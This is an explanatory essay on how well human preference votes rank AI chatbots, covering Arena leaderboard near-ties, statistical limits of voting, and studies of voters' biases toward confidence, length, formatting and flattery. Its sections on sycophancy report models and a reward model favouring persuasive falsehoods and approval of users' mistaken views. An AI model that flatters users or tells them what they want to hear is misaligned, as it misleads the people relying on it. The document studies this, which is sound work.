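Information theory gives a way to measure what one vote is worth. One *bit* is the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A vote from someone who is right with probability $p$ carries

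$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For $p$ = 55% this is about 0.007 bits, and for $p$ = 90% it is 0.53. More than 160 independent evaluators at 55% would have to vote before their majority was right as often as one specialist at 90%.

The formula gives the same result for 45% as for 55%. Someone who knows that each member of a group of 101 is right 45% of the time can do the opposite of what the majority recommends and be right 84% of the time. But suppose she doesn't know whether the figure is 45% or 55%, considers both equally likely, and sees the group vote 60 to 41 for answer A. That vote is as likely if A is correct and the members are right 55% of the time as it is if B is correct and they are right 45% of the time, so if she considered A and B equally likely before the vote, she still should afterwards.

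She could test the group on questions with known answers, but she would have to assume that its errors run in the same direction on the questions nobody can check. Someone who had tested professional Go players on ordinary moves would have learned, correctly, to trust their preferences, and would presumably have rejected move 37.

### Errors that evaluators share

Condorcet assumed that voters make their mistakes independently. Evaluators who rely on surface appeal do not, because they all see the same well-written answer.

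In the earlier case, the better-written answer is correct in 60% of pairs. If each of 101 evaluators chooses that answer 73% of the time, each is right about 55% of the time, as in Condorcet's calculation. But the majority now chooses the better-written answer almost every time, so it is right in 60% of pairs instead of the 84% that Condorcet's calculation gives, and adding evaluators would not raise its accuracy above 60%.

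In an appendix, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a standard formula for this effect. If a single vote has variance $v$ and any two votes have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average of $n$ votes is

$$\frac{v}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

When the correlation $\rho$ between two evaluators' being right is zero, the variance of the average vote shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. When $\rho$ is positive, the variance never falls below $v\rho$, where $v$ is the variance of a single vote, so any number of correlated votes is at most as informative as $1/\rho$ independent ones. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.2, so the votes of an entire country would be about as informative as five independent votes. Five independent evaluators who are each right 55% of the time produce a correct majority 59% of the time, which is close to the 60% above.

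Much smaller correlations between votes matter when two models are close. Lee calculates that detecting a 55% preference for one model takes 1,051 independent votes. It takes 1,174 votes if the correlation is 0.0001, and no number of votes is enough if it is 0.001.

Lee looked for such correlations among Arena votes on the same prompt and found practically none, since visitors seldom enter the same prompt twice. This is reassuring about how precisely the votes measure what people prefer, but it doesn't rule out a taste that voters share across all prompts, such as a liking for a confident tone.

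### How many votes a small lead requires

Lee's main question is how many votes it takes to establish that people prefer one model to another at all. When two models are nearly tied, the standard error of the vote share, which is its typical random error, is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Researchers commonly want at most a 5% chance of declaring a winner when there is none and a 90% chance of noticing a real one. For that, the preference margin $\delta$ has to be about 3.24 standard errors, and solving for $n$ gives

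$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

If 56% of voters prefer one model, the margin above 50%, $\delta$, is 0.06, and the comparison needs about 731 votes, not counting ties. Halving $\delta$ quadruples the number of votes needed.

The rule also shows that random mistakes do less harm than shared ones. If one voter in ten accidentally clicks on the wrong answer, the 56% preference appears as 54.8%, and the comparison needs about 1,140 votes instead of 731. The company can still identify the preferred model by paying for the extra votes.

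Lee applied the rule to 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. In the median pair, the favourite won 82% of the votes, a lead that 26 votes would be enough to detect. But six pairs were within 10 percentage points of an even split, and these typically needed about 506 votes, more than such comparisons usually receive. Margins after the first 50 votes closely tracked the final ones, so the near-ties were not an accident of early voting. Lee also proves that if the difference between two models is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, no way of choosing prompts does much better than sampling each kind in proportion.

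He writes in his abstract that most comparisons have small margins, but these 34 pairs don't support this. He is still right that a test that finds no winner may have had too few votes, and that nobody should report it as evidence that two models are equal.

### Near-ties at the top of Arena

Arena's current leaders are much closer together than most of Lee's pairs. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the text ranking for the week to 6 September. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,507 points, and the tenth model had 1,492. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 15-point lead means that people choose the first model over the tenth in about 52.2% of decisive votes. Confirming such a lead in direct comparisons would take about 5,600 votes.

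Second place belonged to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company, with 1,505 points. Two points correspond to a vote share of about 50.3%, and confirming that would take over 300,000 direct votes. At that time Fable 5 had 27,189 votes against all its opponents together, and Opus 4.6 had 72,099. (Arena also draws on votes against other models, so Lee's rule is only a yardstick here. But the published uncertainty was 5 points for one model and 4 for the other, so two points could easily have been chance.)

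More votes have not separated the two models. Arena scored them one point apart on 20 September, at 1,506 and 1,505. They were still one point apart on 22 November, at 1,504 and 1,503, after Fable 5 had received another 18,000 votes (Arena, 2026). Confirming a one-point lead would take about 1.3 million votes comparing the two directly.

New models from Google now hold the first three places in the table, and the gap between first and tenth has grown from 15 points to 26. Even with that gap, the first-place model would be expected to win only 53.7% of votes against the tenth.

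Some of these models differ more on benchmarks with known answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table below shows this score and the Arena text score for four Anthropic models. The Arena score for Opus 4.8 comes from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for 23–29 November, and the other three come from Arena's own table.

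| Model | Released (2026) | Epoch Capabilities Index (uncertainty range) | Arena text score, late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.6 (152.3–163.1) | 1,503 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 156.3 (153.5–163.9) | 1,501 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 158.3 (154.6–165.9) | 1,482 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 (158.2–169.2) | 1,504 |

The index rises with every release, while the Arena score stays level, drops by about 20 points for Opus 4.8 and then recovers. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.6 by 5.4 points on the index but by one point on Arena. The index rose by 11 points in the ten months between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Fable 5, so a 5.4-point lead equals about five months of progress at that pace.

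Discrepancies between companies are larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same index score, 153.8 and 153.4. In Arena's table, Gemini 3 Pro is 24th and GPT-5.2 is 108th, seven places below a version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025. Ranks exaggerate differences when scores are close together, but voters evidently respond to something that the index doesn't measure.

The index is also an imperfect measure of hidden quality. Its uncertainty ranges for Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 overlap, so their order is likely but not certain. Epoch AI gives one score per model, whereas Arena ranks particular settings of a model. People may also reasonably want things from a chatbot that no benchmark tests. Still, if Fable 5 is the more capable model, this has not shown up in over a hundred thousand votes involving the two.

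### Are everyday prompts too easy?

One explanation is that voters can't see the difference, which in the vote model means that $a$ is small. Another is that there is little difference to see, because $\Delta q$ is small on the prompts that people enter. Arena describes the text ranking as a measure of which model is best at "everyday chat". If someone asks for a birthday message or a way to remove a wine stain, both models probably answer well, and even a perfect evaluator would have only style to compare. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right, because votes depend only on the product of $a$ and $\Delta q$.

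Arena's web development ranking for the same week in September offers some evidence. First place had 1,797 points and tenth place 1,625. That 172-point lead corresponds to first place winning 73% of votes against tenth, and about 50 votes would be enough to confirm the lead. IT之家 warns against comparing scores across rankings, and the two top tens contain different models, so it is better to compare the same two models on both. On text, Claude Fable 5.1 was 3 points behind its predecessor, Fable 5, well within the margin of error. On web development it was 133 points ahead, which means voters chose it 68% of the time.

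So people can tell these two models apart, given the right task. This fits the idea that everyday prompts are too easy, since building a website leaves more room for failure than answering a question. It also fits the other explanation, since voters can verify websites by opening them, clicking on the buttons and seeing which one breaks. A web development task may increase both $\Delta q$ and $a$.

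Arena's separate coding ranking is a hint that seeing the result matters. It presumably consists of programming questions from the ordinary chat window, where voters read code but don't necessarily run it. First and tenth place were only 19 points apart that week, even though programming is more substantial than small talk. But seeing code run does not guarantee a clear preference. Lee analysed votes from BigCodeArena, where voters do see it run, and 41% of the comparisons were within 10 points of even.

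Lee believes that a carefully chosen set of prompts separates models better than the open Arena does. He cites MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured tasks where win rates varied less from prompt to prompt. But contrary to his claim, the median margin he reports is smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 percentage points) than on Arena (32.1). His data therefore give the easy-prompt explanation little support.

Easy prompts probably account for much of the crowding, because so much of what people ask chatbots is easy. In that case the voters would not be at fault, but their votes would be no more useful for judging advanced models. A tie between strong models doesn't show how they compare on difficult work, whether they tie because the prompts are easy or because voters cannot recognise the better answer to a difficult prompt.

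### One score per model

The calculations so far assume that a model's score predicts its results against every opponent. This relies on *Luce's choice axiom*, which the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. It states that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what other options are available. For pairs, the axiom implies the multiplication rule that the Bradley–Terry model uses to compare AI models that were never judged against each other.

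The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 to giving each option a single score. In his example, two recordings of the same piece of music differ in a few details, so most listeners agree on which is better. Listeners are divided when they compare either recording with a different piece, because that choice is a matter of taste. They therefore choose the better recording over the other more often than single scores would predict.

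In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Based on how the large and small versions of Llama 3 did against the same other models, the large one should beat the small one 60.3% of the time. It won 64.7% of their 7,797 direct meetings. The paper expresses such differences as a multiplier on the logarithm of the odds, which was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from one company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% into 76%. In a smaller set of newer votes, results differed from predictions in the same direction.

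Thurstone's law explains how this can happen, since a small difference between two answers is easier to see when they make correlated impressions. The more alike two models' answers were in wording and formatting, the more decisive the votes between them tended to be. Similarity of meaning predicted decisiveness less well. Nobody in this study checked which answers were correct, so the results don't show whether voters attend more to substance when the style is the same.

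Arena's votes contradict the multiplication rule, but they can't test the full axiom because Arena never offers three answers at once. To test it, Bakshi and colleagues asked four AI judges to choose among two or three answers, 138,400 times in all. When the third answer came from a near-copy of one of the other two models, it took votes mainly from that model, contrary to the axiom. The effect was small, shifting the odds by about 10%, and among choices on the same prompt it was clear for only two of the four judges. The effect was also clear in human ratings from another dataset for one pair of models.

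Correcting for related models barely changes the leaderboard. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and no model moved by more than 8 points. The failure matters more to a developer checking whether its new version beats the old one, because Arena's scores understate the gap between the two. In simulations, about 260 votes directly comparing the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many there were.

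However, the correction makes little difference to the comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Multiplying the two-point lead from September by 1.12 still gives a vote share of only 50.3%, and confirming that would take about 250,000 direct votes.

### Two votes out of 57,000

When the leaders are this close, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader in an older Arena dataset. They could not test every combination, so they used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed those and recalculated the ranking.

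Removing two votes moved first place from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to its January 2024 successor. MIT's *Study* (2026) puts the total at more than 57,000 votes, so the two made up 0.0035% of the data.

In both votes, the January version lost to a far weaker model. One visitor asked how to make Python code that others could install and preferred Vicuna-13b's answer. Another asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B's. In Arena's November 2026 table, those two models rank 393rd and 404th out of 427.

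Upsets have this much influence because, in the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's pull on a model's score is proportional to the gap between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of winning. If a model has a predicted 95% chance of winning, a win has a pull of only 0.05, while a loss has a pull of 0.95. A loss to an equal opponent has a pull of 0.5. One careless vote for a very weak model can therefore outweigh many ordinary votes.

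The finding is less alarming than it sounds. Huang and colleagues searched for the two most damaging votes, and removing two votes at random would almost never have had this effect. The effect also required a near tie at the top. The two versions of GPT-4 are still next to each other in the November 2026 table, at 283rd and 284th, with the January version now ahead. The older ranking had not established which of them people preferred, and applying Lee's rule would also have shown this.

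The ranking on a second platform, which had expert evaluators and better prompts, was harder to change. Replacing the leader required removing 83 of 2,575 judgments, about 3%. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, thinks many of the influential votes on the public platform were mistakes, because one answer often seemed clearly better and the visitor had chosen the other. She says visitors may have misclicked, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

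The researchers suggest asking voters how confident they are. This would probably identify people who know they are guessing, but it would not identify a voter who finds a fluent but wrong proof convincing, because she would report high confidence.

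## What people respond to when they cannot check

A voter who finds a wrong proof convincing is responding to something on the page. Researchers have used two methods to find out what that is. Some change one feature of an answer and see whether people judge it differently. Others search thousands of existing votes for features that winning answers share. Only the first method can show that a feature caused the choice.

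### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write a total of 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to write assertively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", or cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Others asked for technical language or for words suited to a child. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. A change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

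The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially when the tone was confident. For answers written without special instructions, the share they marked as factually wrong was 16.2 percentage points below the researchers' figure. The gap was 22.3 points for assertive answers and 5.3 points for cautious ones. The crowdworkers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and claimed less.

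Technical language, by contrast, showed no sign of hiding mistakes in this test. Crowdworkers reported about the same rate of factual errors in simple and technical answers, although the researchers found fewer in the technical ones.

Average quality ratings were 3.84 for assertive answers, 3.75 for ordinary ones and 2.95 for cautious ones, so sounding unsure lowered ratings far more than extra confidence raised them. This is a problem for anyone who wants models to admit uncertainty, since an honest "I'm not certain" is especially useful to someone who can't check the answer.

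In a separate test on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall quality rating more than any other error. Factual errors and misreporting information from the user's request had much less effect.

The study also included answers to the wrong question, to check that the crowdworkers were paying attention. The crowdworkers correctly rated these lower over 97% of the time. But they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have influenced their judgment of its facts. If so, asking evaluators to rate accuracy separately from style will only partly separate the two.

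### Well-written falsehoods

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, one reply corrected the user and explained why, and another agreed as persuasively as possible. To produce the second reply, they told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions, and used a reward model to pick the best. Five crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, compared each pair, giving 1,330 judgments.

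People usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The easiest group included the claim that vaccines are dangerous, and the hardest included the claims that the Sun looks yellow from space and that all cells have a nucleus. In the vote model from the previous section, these evaluators' weight on hidden quality was above zero, but it fell as the questions approached the limits of their knowledge.

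The test was harsh, since chatbots don't normally write thousands of false replies and submit the best one, though the researchers argue that a very capable sycophantic model might write replies like these. They measured difficulty by Claude 2's estimate of how likely each misconception was to be true, which is only a rough guide to what people find hard. They also concede that a few of the "misconceptions" may be correct.

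They ran the same comparison on the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human choices. When the correction was a bare remark like "That seems wrong to me", the reward model preferred the persuasive falsehood for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the falsehood 45% of the time. A bare correction isn't very helpful, so it partly deserves a low score, but being right was far from enough to make the reward model prefer a response.

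### Agreement with the person who asks

The crowdworkers in that experiment were judging replies to somebody else. People may be less objective when an answer concerns their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being someone who had described a dispute on an online forum, where members voted that the person was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what that person had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

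People who received approval rated the reply's quality 9 to 15% higher. They trusted the adviser more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They were also more convinced that they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the other two experiments. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

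Friendliness doesn't explain this. In one experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and this made no detectable difference to how right people felt. In another, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it higher, but it influenced them no more than it influenced the others.

The participants gave absolute ratings, and each saw only one kind of reply, so we can't tell from the experiments which kind they would have chosen side by side. Seeing a critical reply next to the flattering one might have alerted them to the flattery or made it more welcome. The experiments also had no neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They used a forum's consensus to decide who was in the wrong, which is a weaker test than a fact.

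Even so, users are badly placed to verify an answer to this kind of question, because they know only their own side of the story. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which might have made users think again. Some participants called a model "objective" or "fair" when it had merely echoed them.

The same preference shows up, though less strongly, in the data that companies use for training. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, and estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

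But an answer that agrees with the user is often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They had an AI grader score how far each answer challenged or supported the user, then compared preferred answers with rejected ones in three datasets: one from Anthropic, one from Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries to study diverse values.

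In Arena's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest, a gap of 8.6 points between more and less. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right, reaching 14.2 points on valid factual claims in Arena's data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, conclude that this weakens the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

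In their breakdown, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer rose to 23.4 points in Arena's data when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships. The gap for such claims was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers only imagined having written the request. The pattern fits what Cheng and colleagues found, although the datasets also differ in which models wrote the answers and what people asked about.

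People don't say they want flattery. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views. These were brief answers in a longer survey, so they probably show what came to mind first. Still, the requests differ from the votes, and Kazeev and Phan described the same difference between what people ask for and what they choose.

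### Citations, bold text and vocabulary

Citations should help people who cannot check an answer from their own knowledge, since they can read the source. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined how people use them. For seven weeks in 2025, Arena's website had a separate tab where both anonymous models could search the web. Users held about 24,000 conversations there and cast over 12,000 votes.

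To find out what voters preferred, the researchers added differences between the two answers, such as length, to the Bradley–Terry model. The model then estimates a weight for each feature, as well as a strength for each AI system. Longer answers tended to win (weight 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209). Length mattered less than half as much when users wanted to look up a simple fact.

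For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Citations that supported their claims had a weight of 0.29 and citations to irrelevant pages had a weight of 0.27, so voters apparently gave the two almost equal credit. Citations to pages that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its French-language votes. They measured more features than earlier researchers had, including headings, lists, emoji, readability and variety of vocabulary. They measured variety as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, so that long answers wouldn't score lower just for being long. When they estimated all the features together, on the 127,092 votes with complete measurements,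 each standard deviation of varied vocabulary raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, of bold text by 11.0%, and of length by 8.3%. Readability made little difference.

The table below converts these estimates into vote shares. Each row shows how often an answer would beat an otherwise evenly matched rival if it had one standardised unit more of the feature. The studies scale and combine features differently, so comparisons between them are only rough.

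| Feature | Study | Expected vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Miroyan and colleagues | 58.3% |
| Citations that support the claim | Miroyan and colleagues | 57.2% |
| Irrelevant citations | Miroyan and colleagues | 56.7% |
| Number of citations | Miroyan and colleagues | 55.2% |
| Varied vocabulary | Zilinskas and colleagues | 53.9% |
| Bold text | Zilinskas and colleagues | 52.6% |
| Length | Zilinskas and colleagues | 52.0% |

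These advantages are small, but the leading models have similar scores. The French estimate for bold text equals about 18 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between first and tenth place in early September.

The individual estimates are also uncertain, because long answers tend to contain more bold text, lists and headings. Considered alone, bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19.0% with the other formatting features included, and to 11.0% with everything included. We can be fairly sure that length and formatting together were associated with winning, but less sure how much each feature contributed.

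### When longer answers are better answers

These preferences may reflect real differences in quality, not only bias. A longer answer may win because it covers something the shorter one left out. Bold text can help a reader find the main point, and an answer with varied vocabulary may be more specific.

The vote model makes the problem clearer. Suppose that an answer's lead in style tends to come with a lead in quality, so that on average $\Delta q = c\,\Delta s$. An analyst who can measure style but not quality will then estimate a weight on style of roughly

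$$\hat b \approx b + a\,c$$

where $a$ and $b$ are, as before, the voters' true weights on quality and style. The French figure for bold text corresponds to a $\hat b$ of about 0.10. Voters would produce this number if they liked bold text for its own sake and it had nothing to do with quality ($b = 0.10$, $c = 0$). They would also produce it if they didn't care about bold text at all but recognised better answers, which happened to contain more of it ($b = 0$, $a = 1$, $c = 0.10$). Removing the effect of style from the ranking corrects an error in the first case and introduces one in the second.

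Zilinskas and colleagues can rule out part of the second explanation. Their analysis estimates a separate strength for each model, so it allows for the possibility that better models use more bold text in general. But they can't tell from it whether a given model's answers are better when they contain more bold text.

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the site's own style adjustment moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted ranking more believable, but only because they already expected GPT-5.3 to be better.

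A fairer test is to compare the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. If the adjustment removed bias, the adjusted ranking should have agreed more closely with these benchmarks, but it didn't. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation with that index (1 would mean the same order) was 0.717 for the raw votes, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. The formatting adjustment made agreement slightly worse on all seven benchmarks in the comparison.

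None of those seven differences was large enough to rule out chance, and the sample didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether the biggest moves were improvements. But the French votes also don't provide evidence that style adjustment reveals which models are really better. The researchers recommend that sites publish both rankings. They also propose distinguishing between the two explanations by showing voters answers with identical content and adding or removing the formatting at random.

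### Do voters get it wrong?

The harshest criticism of Arena comes from Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and evaluations to AI developers and so gains if they lose faith in Arena's public votes. It says it reviewed 500 of those votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake tin (about 64 square inches) is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches). In the other, the winning answer misstated when Dorothy says a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz*.

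Surge disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes. If every vote named a winner, voters matched Surge's judgment about as often as coin flips would have. But Surge doesn't explain how it selected the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, or how it counted ties. Two striking mistakes show that voters sometimes reward errors, but not how often they do.

Arena's own researchers, Miroyan and colleagues, got a more favourable result when they asked three experts to judge 100 comparisons from the search tab. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 77%.

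Even an exact figure would not show how often the users were right. If the experts were always right, the users were right 68% of the time. If experts and users were equally good and made their mistakes independently, each was right about 80% of the time, because both would be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which adds up to 68% agreement. If both groups liked well-cited answers, they could agree often without either being especially accurate. The researchers were only checking that users didn't vote at random, and they say they don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. They add that only the user knows what she wanted from her question, so some disagreements may be the expert's mistake.

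This defence is too modest to answer Surge AI's complaint that companies treat the leaderboard as a measure of quality. According to Surge, LMArena's leaders admit that voters prefer emojis and length to substance, and say they correct for it. Surge thinks no correction can fix such votes, because unpaid visitors have no reason to be thoughtful and skim for two seconds before clicking, though it gives no data to support the two-second figure.

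### Inability or haste?

Surge blames haste, and its own examples support that. Anyone who can multiply can compare two cake tins, and anyone with the film can find the scene, so neither vote is evidence of what happens when people can't check. More time or better pay helps people who are rushing but does little for someone who lacks the knowledge to find the mistake, so it matters which problem a company has.

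The other studies show several signs of haste. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, some crowdworkers had to mark whether an answer misrepresented information from the request. For a news summary, the request included the article, so they could check the summary without outside knowledge. They still missed many of these errors, with a shortfall of 10.6 points for ordinary answers and 16.9 for assertive ones. They had passed the attention checks, but those required noticing an answer to the wrong question, which takes much less effort than comparing a summary with its source.

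Irrelevant citations are similar. Most users could open a link and see that the page is about something else. But the answers typically cited about six sources each, so checking two answers would mean opening about a dozen pages to cast one vote. An unpaid visitor could reasonably skip that. In the French data, the median answer was 691 tokens, or very roughly 450 words, so just reading two would take about four minutes.

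The French votes also hint that involvement makes people less swayed by formatting. Bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 15.8% in conversations with a single question, but by only 3.1% when people had exchanged several messages before voting. The weight on varied vocabulary barely changed. People who have seen how a model handles follow-up questions may rely less on how its answers look. But users decide for themselves whether to continue, so the difference may instead reflect who keeps talking.

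The clearest evidence of inability to check comes from Sharma and colleagues. Their crowdworkers did worse on harder misconceptions, as we'd expect if knowledge were the limit. But they were also told not to look anything up. A web search would have exposed many of the false claims, so the experiment partly created the inability it measured. It is a good imitation of questions where no search would help, but it doesn't show how well people would do on these questions with a browser.

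Neither explanation fits the people who discussed their own quarrels with a chatbot, either. They spent eight rounds of messages on something they cared about, so they were hardly rushing, and more expertise would not obviously have helped, since the subject was their own lives. They liked hearing that they were right, so the best remedy in such cases may be to ask somebody else to judge, as Sharma and colleagues did when they used evaluators who didn't hold the misconception.

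An experiment could test whether evaluators miss errors because they rush or because they can't find them. Everyone would judge the same pairs of answers, with known errors, and a random half would get extra time and a search engine. If that half catches errors the others miss, the others were rushing or lacked tools. If it doesn't, the company needs better-qualified evaluators or a different method. Extra time can even do harm, and a later section describes evaluators who grew more confident in wrong answers after doing research.

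## Whether preferences predict later outcomes

Preferences could be useful even if nobody knew what caused them, as long as they predict something that matters. The customer choosing between two pension plans at 40 can't check them, but thirty years later someone can look up which plan left its owners richer. If ten thousand customers had each picked a plan, we could count how often they picked the one that did better. That count would measure the *predictive validity* of their choices, which is how well a judgment predicts an independently observed outcome.

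Whether preferences predict later outcomes depends on the outcome. Customers' choices between retirement plans might predict which plan other customers will prefer, which one a financial adviser would recommend, which one people will buy, or which one will make them richer. If the worse plan has the more reassuring brochure, the brochure may persuade other customers and the adviser too, and the plan may sell well, even though it will leave its buyers poorer at 70.

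### Predicting other people's votes

Another vote is the easiest of these outcomes to predict. Arena publishes provisional scores, called AutoEval, for new models that don't yet have enough human votes. To produce them, Arena trained a reward model on millions of past comparisons. It takes real prompts that two other models have already answered and replaces one of the answers with the new model's. The reward model scores both answers, and the gap between the scores becomes a fractional vote, such as 0.6 for the new model and 0.4 for its opponent. Arena combines these fractional votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates the new model's provisional score in the usual way. This takes under an hour instead of days.

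To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. The rank correlation with the human ranking was above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval's choice matched people's preference for over 90% of pairs more than 10 points apart, and for all pairs more than 15 points apart.

In early September, only 15 points separated first place from tenth, so the perfect record applies to gaps wider than the whole top ten. A high correlation is also easier to reach when the models differ a lot. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of $S$ and AutoEval's errors have a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation between AutoEval's scores and the true ones is

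$$r = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2 + e^2}}$$

Suppose $e$ is 5 points. Among models that differ widely in strength, with an $S$ of 50, the correlation is 0.995. Among models of similar strength, with an $S$ of 5, it falls to 0.71, even though AutoEval's errors are the same size.

Small groups predict the public's preferences less precisely. If 28 of 50 voters choose a model, its true share could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. Lee recommends starting with 30 to 100 decisive votes. If the favourite's share is then below about 55%, the company should plan for a thousand votes or more, switch to a more controlled set of tasks, or admit that it has too few votes to tell.

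AutoEval's success shows that a reward model can learn the pattern in people's votes, but not that the pattern has much to do with correctness, because the model learns only which answers people chose. If voters give credit for irrelevant citations, an accurate reward model will predict that they do. Arena says that the high correlation makes AutoEval accurate enough for critical decisions about which model to select. That is fair if a company wants to know which model Arena's visitors will like, but a hospital choosing a model for diagnosis needs to know whether its diagnoses are correct. Votes agree only partly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, both in the French data and among Arena's current leaders.

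Older votes become less useful even for predicting new votes. Arena says what users consider a good answer keeps changing, so it has to keep retraining the reward model on recent votes.

### What professionals prefer

Arena's visitors may vote within minutes on a subject they know little about. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, avoids both problems. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs in 44 occupations. A typical task would take a professional seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by AI models and by a human professional, spending over an hour on each comparison on average.

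Even so, two professional graders agreed only 71% of the time. An AI grader that OpenAI had trained to imitate them agreed with a human grader 66% of the time, so it predicted a professional's verdict almost as well as another professional did.

The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out for the appearance of its work, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. So the model that graders liked most often was not the one that made the fewest calculation mistakes. The graders may not have been wrong, since someone who orders a slide deck wants it to look good. Claude did better on tasks that involved slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, while GPT-5 did better on plain text.

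Formatting affected the results, though. Black squares had appeared in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced. When the researchers instructed it to look at its files as images and fix what was wrong, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The instructions also told it to check its work for correctness, so appearance may not account for the whole gain. The researchers also could not fully hide which model had done the work. OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

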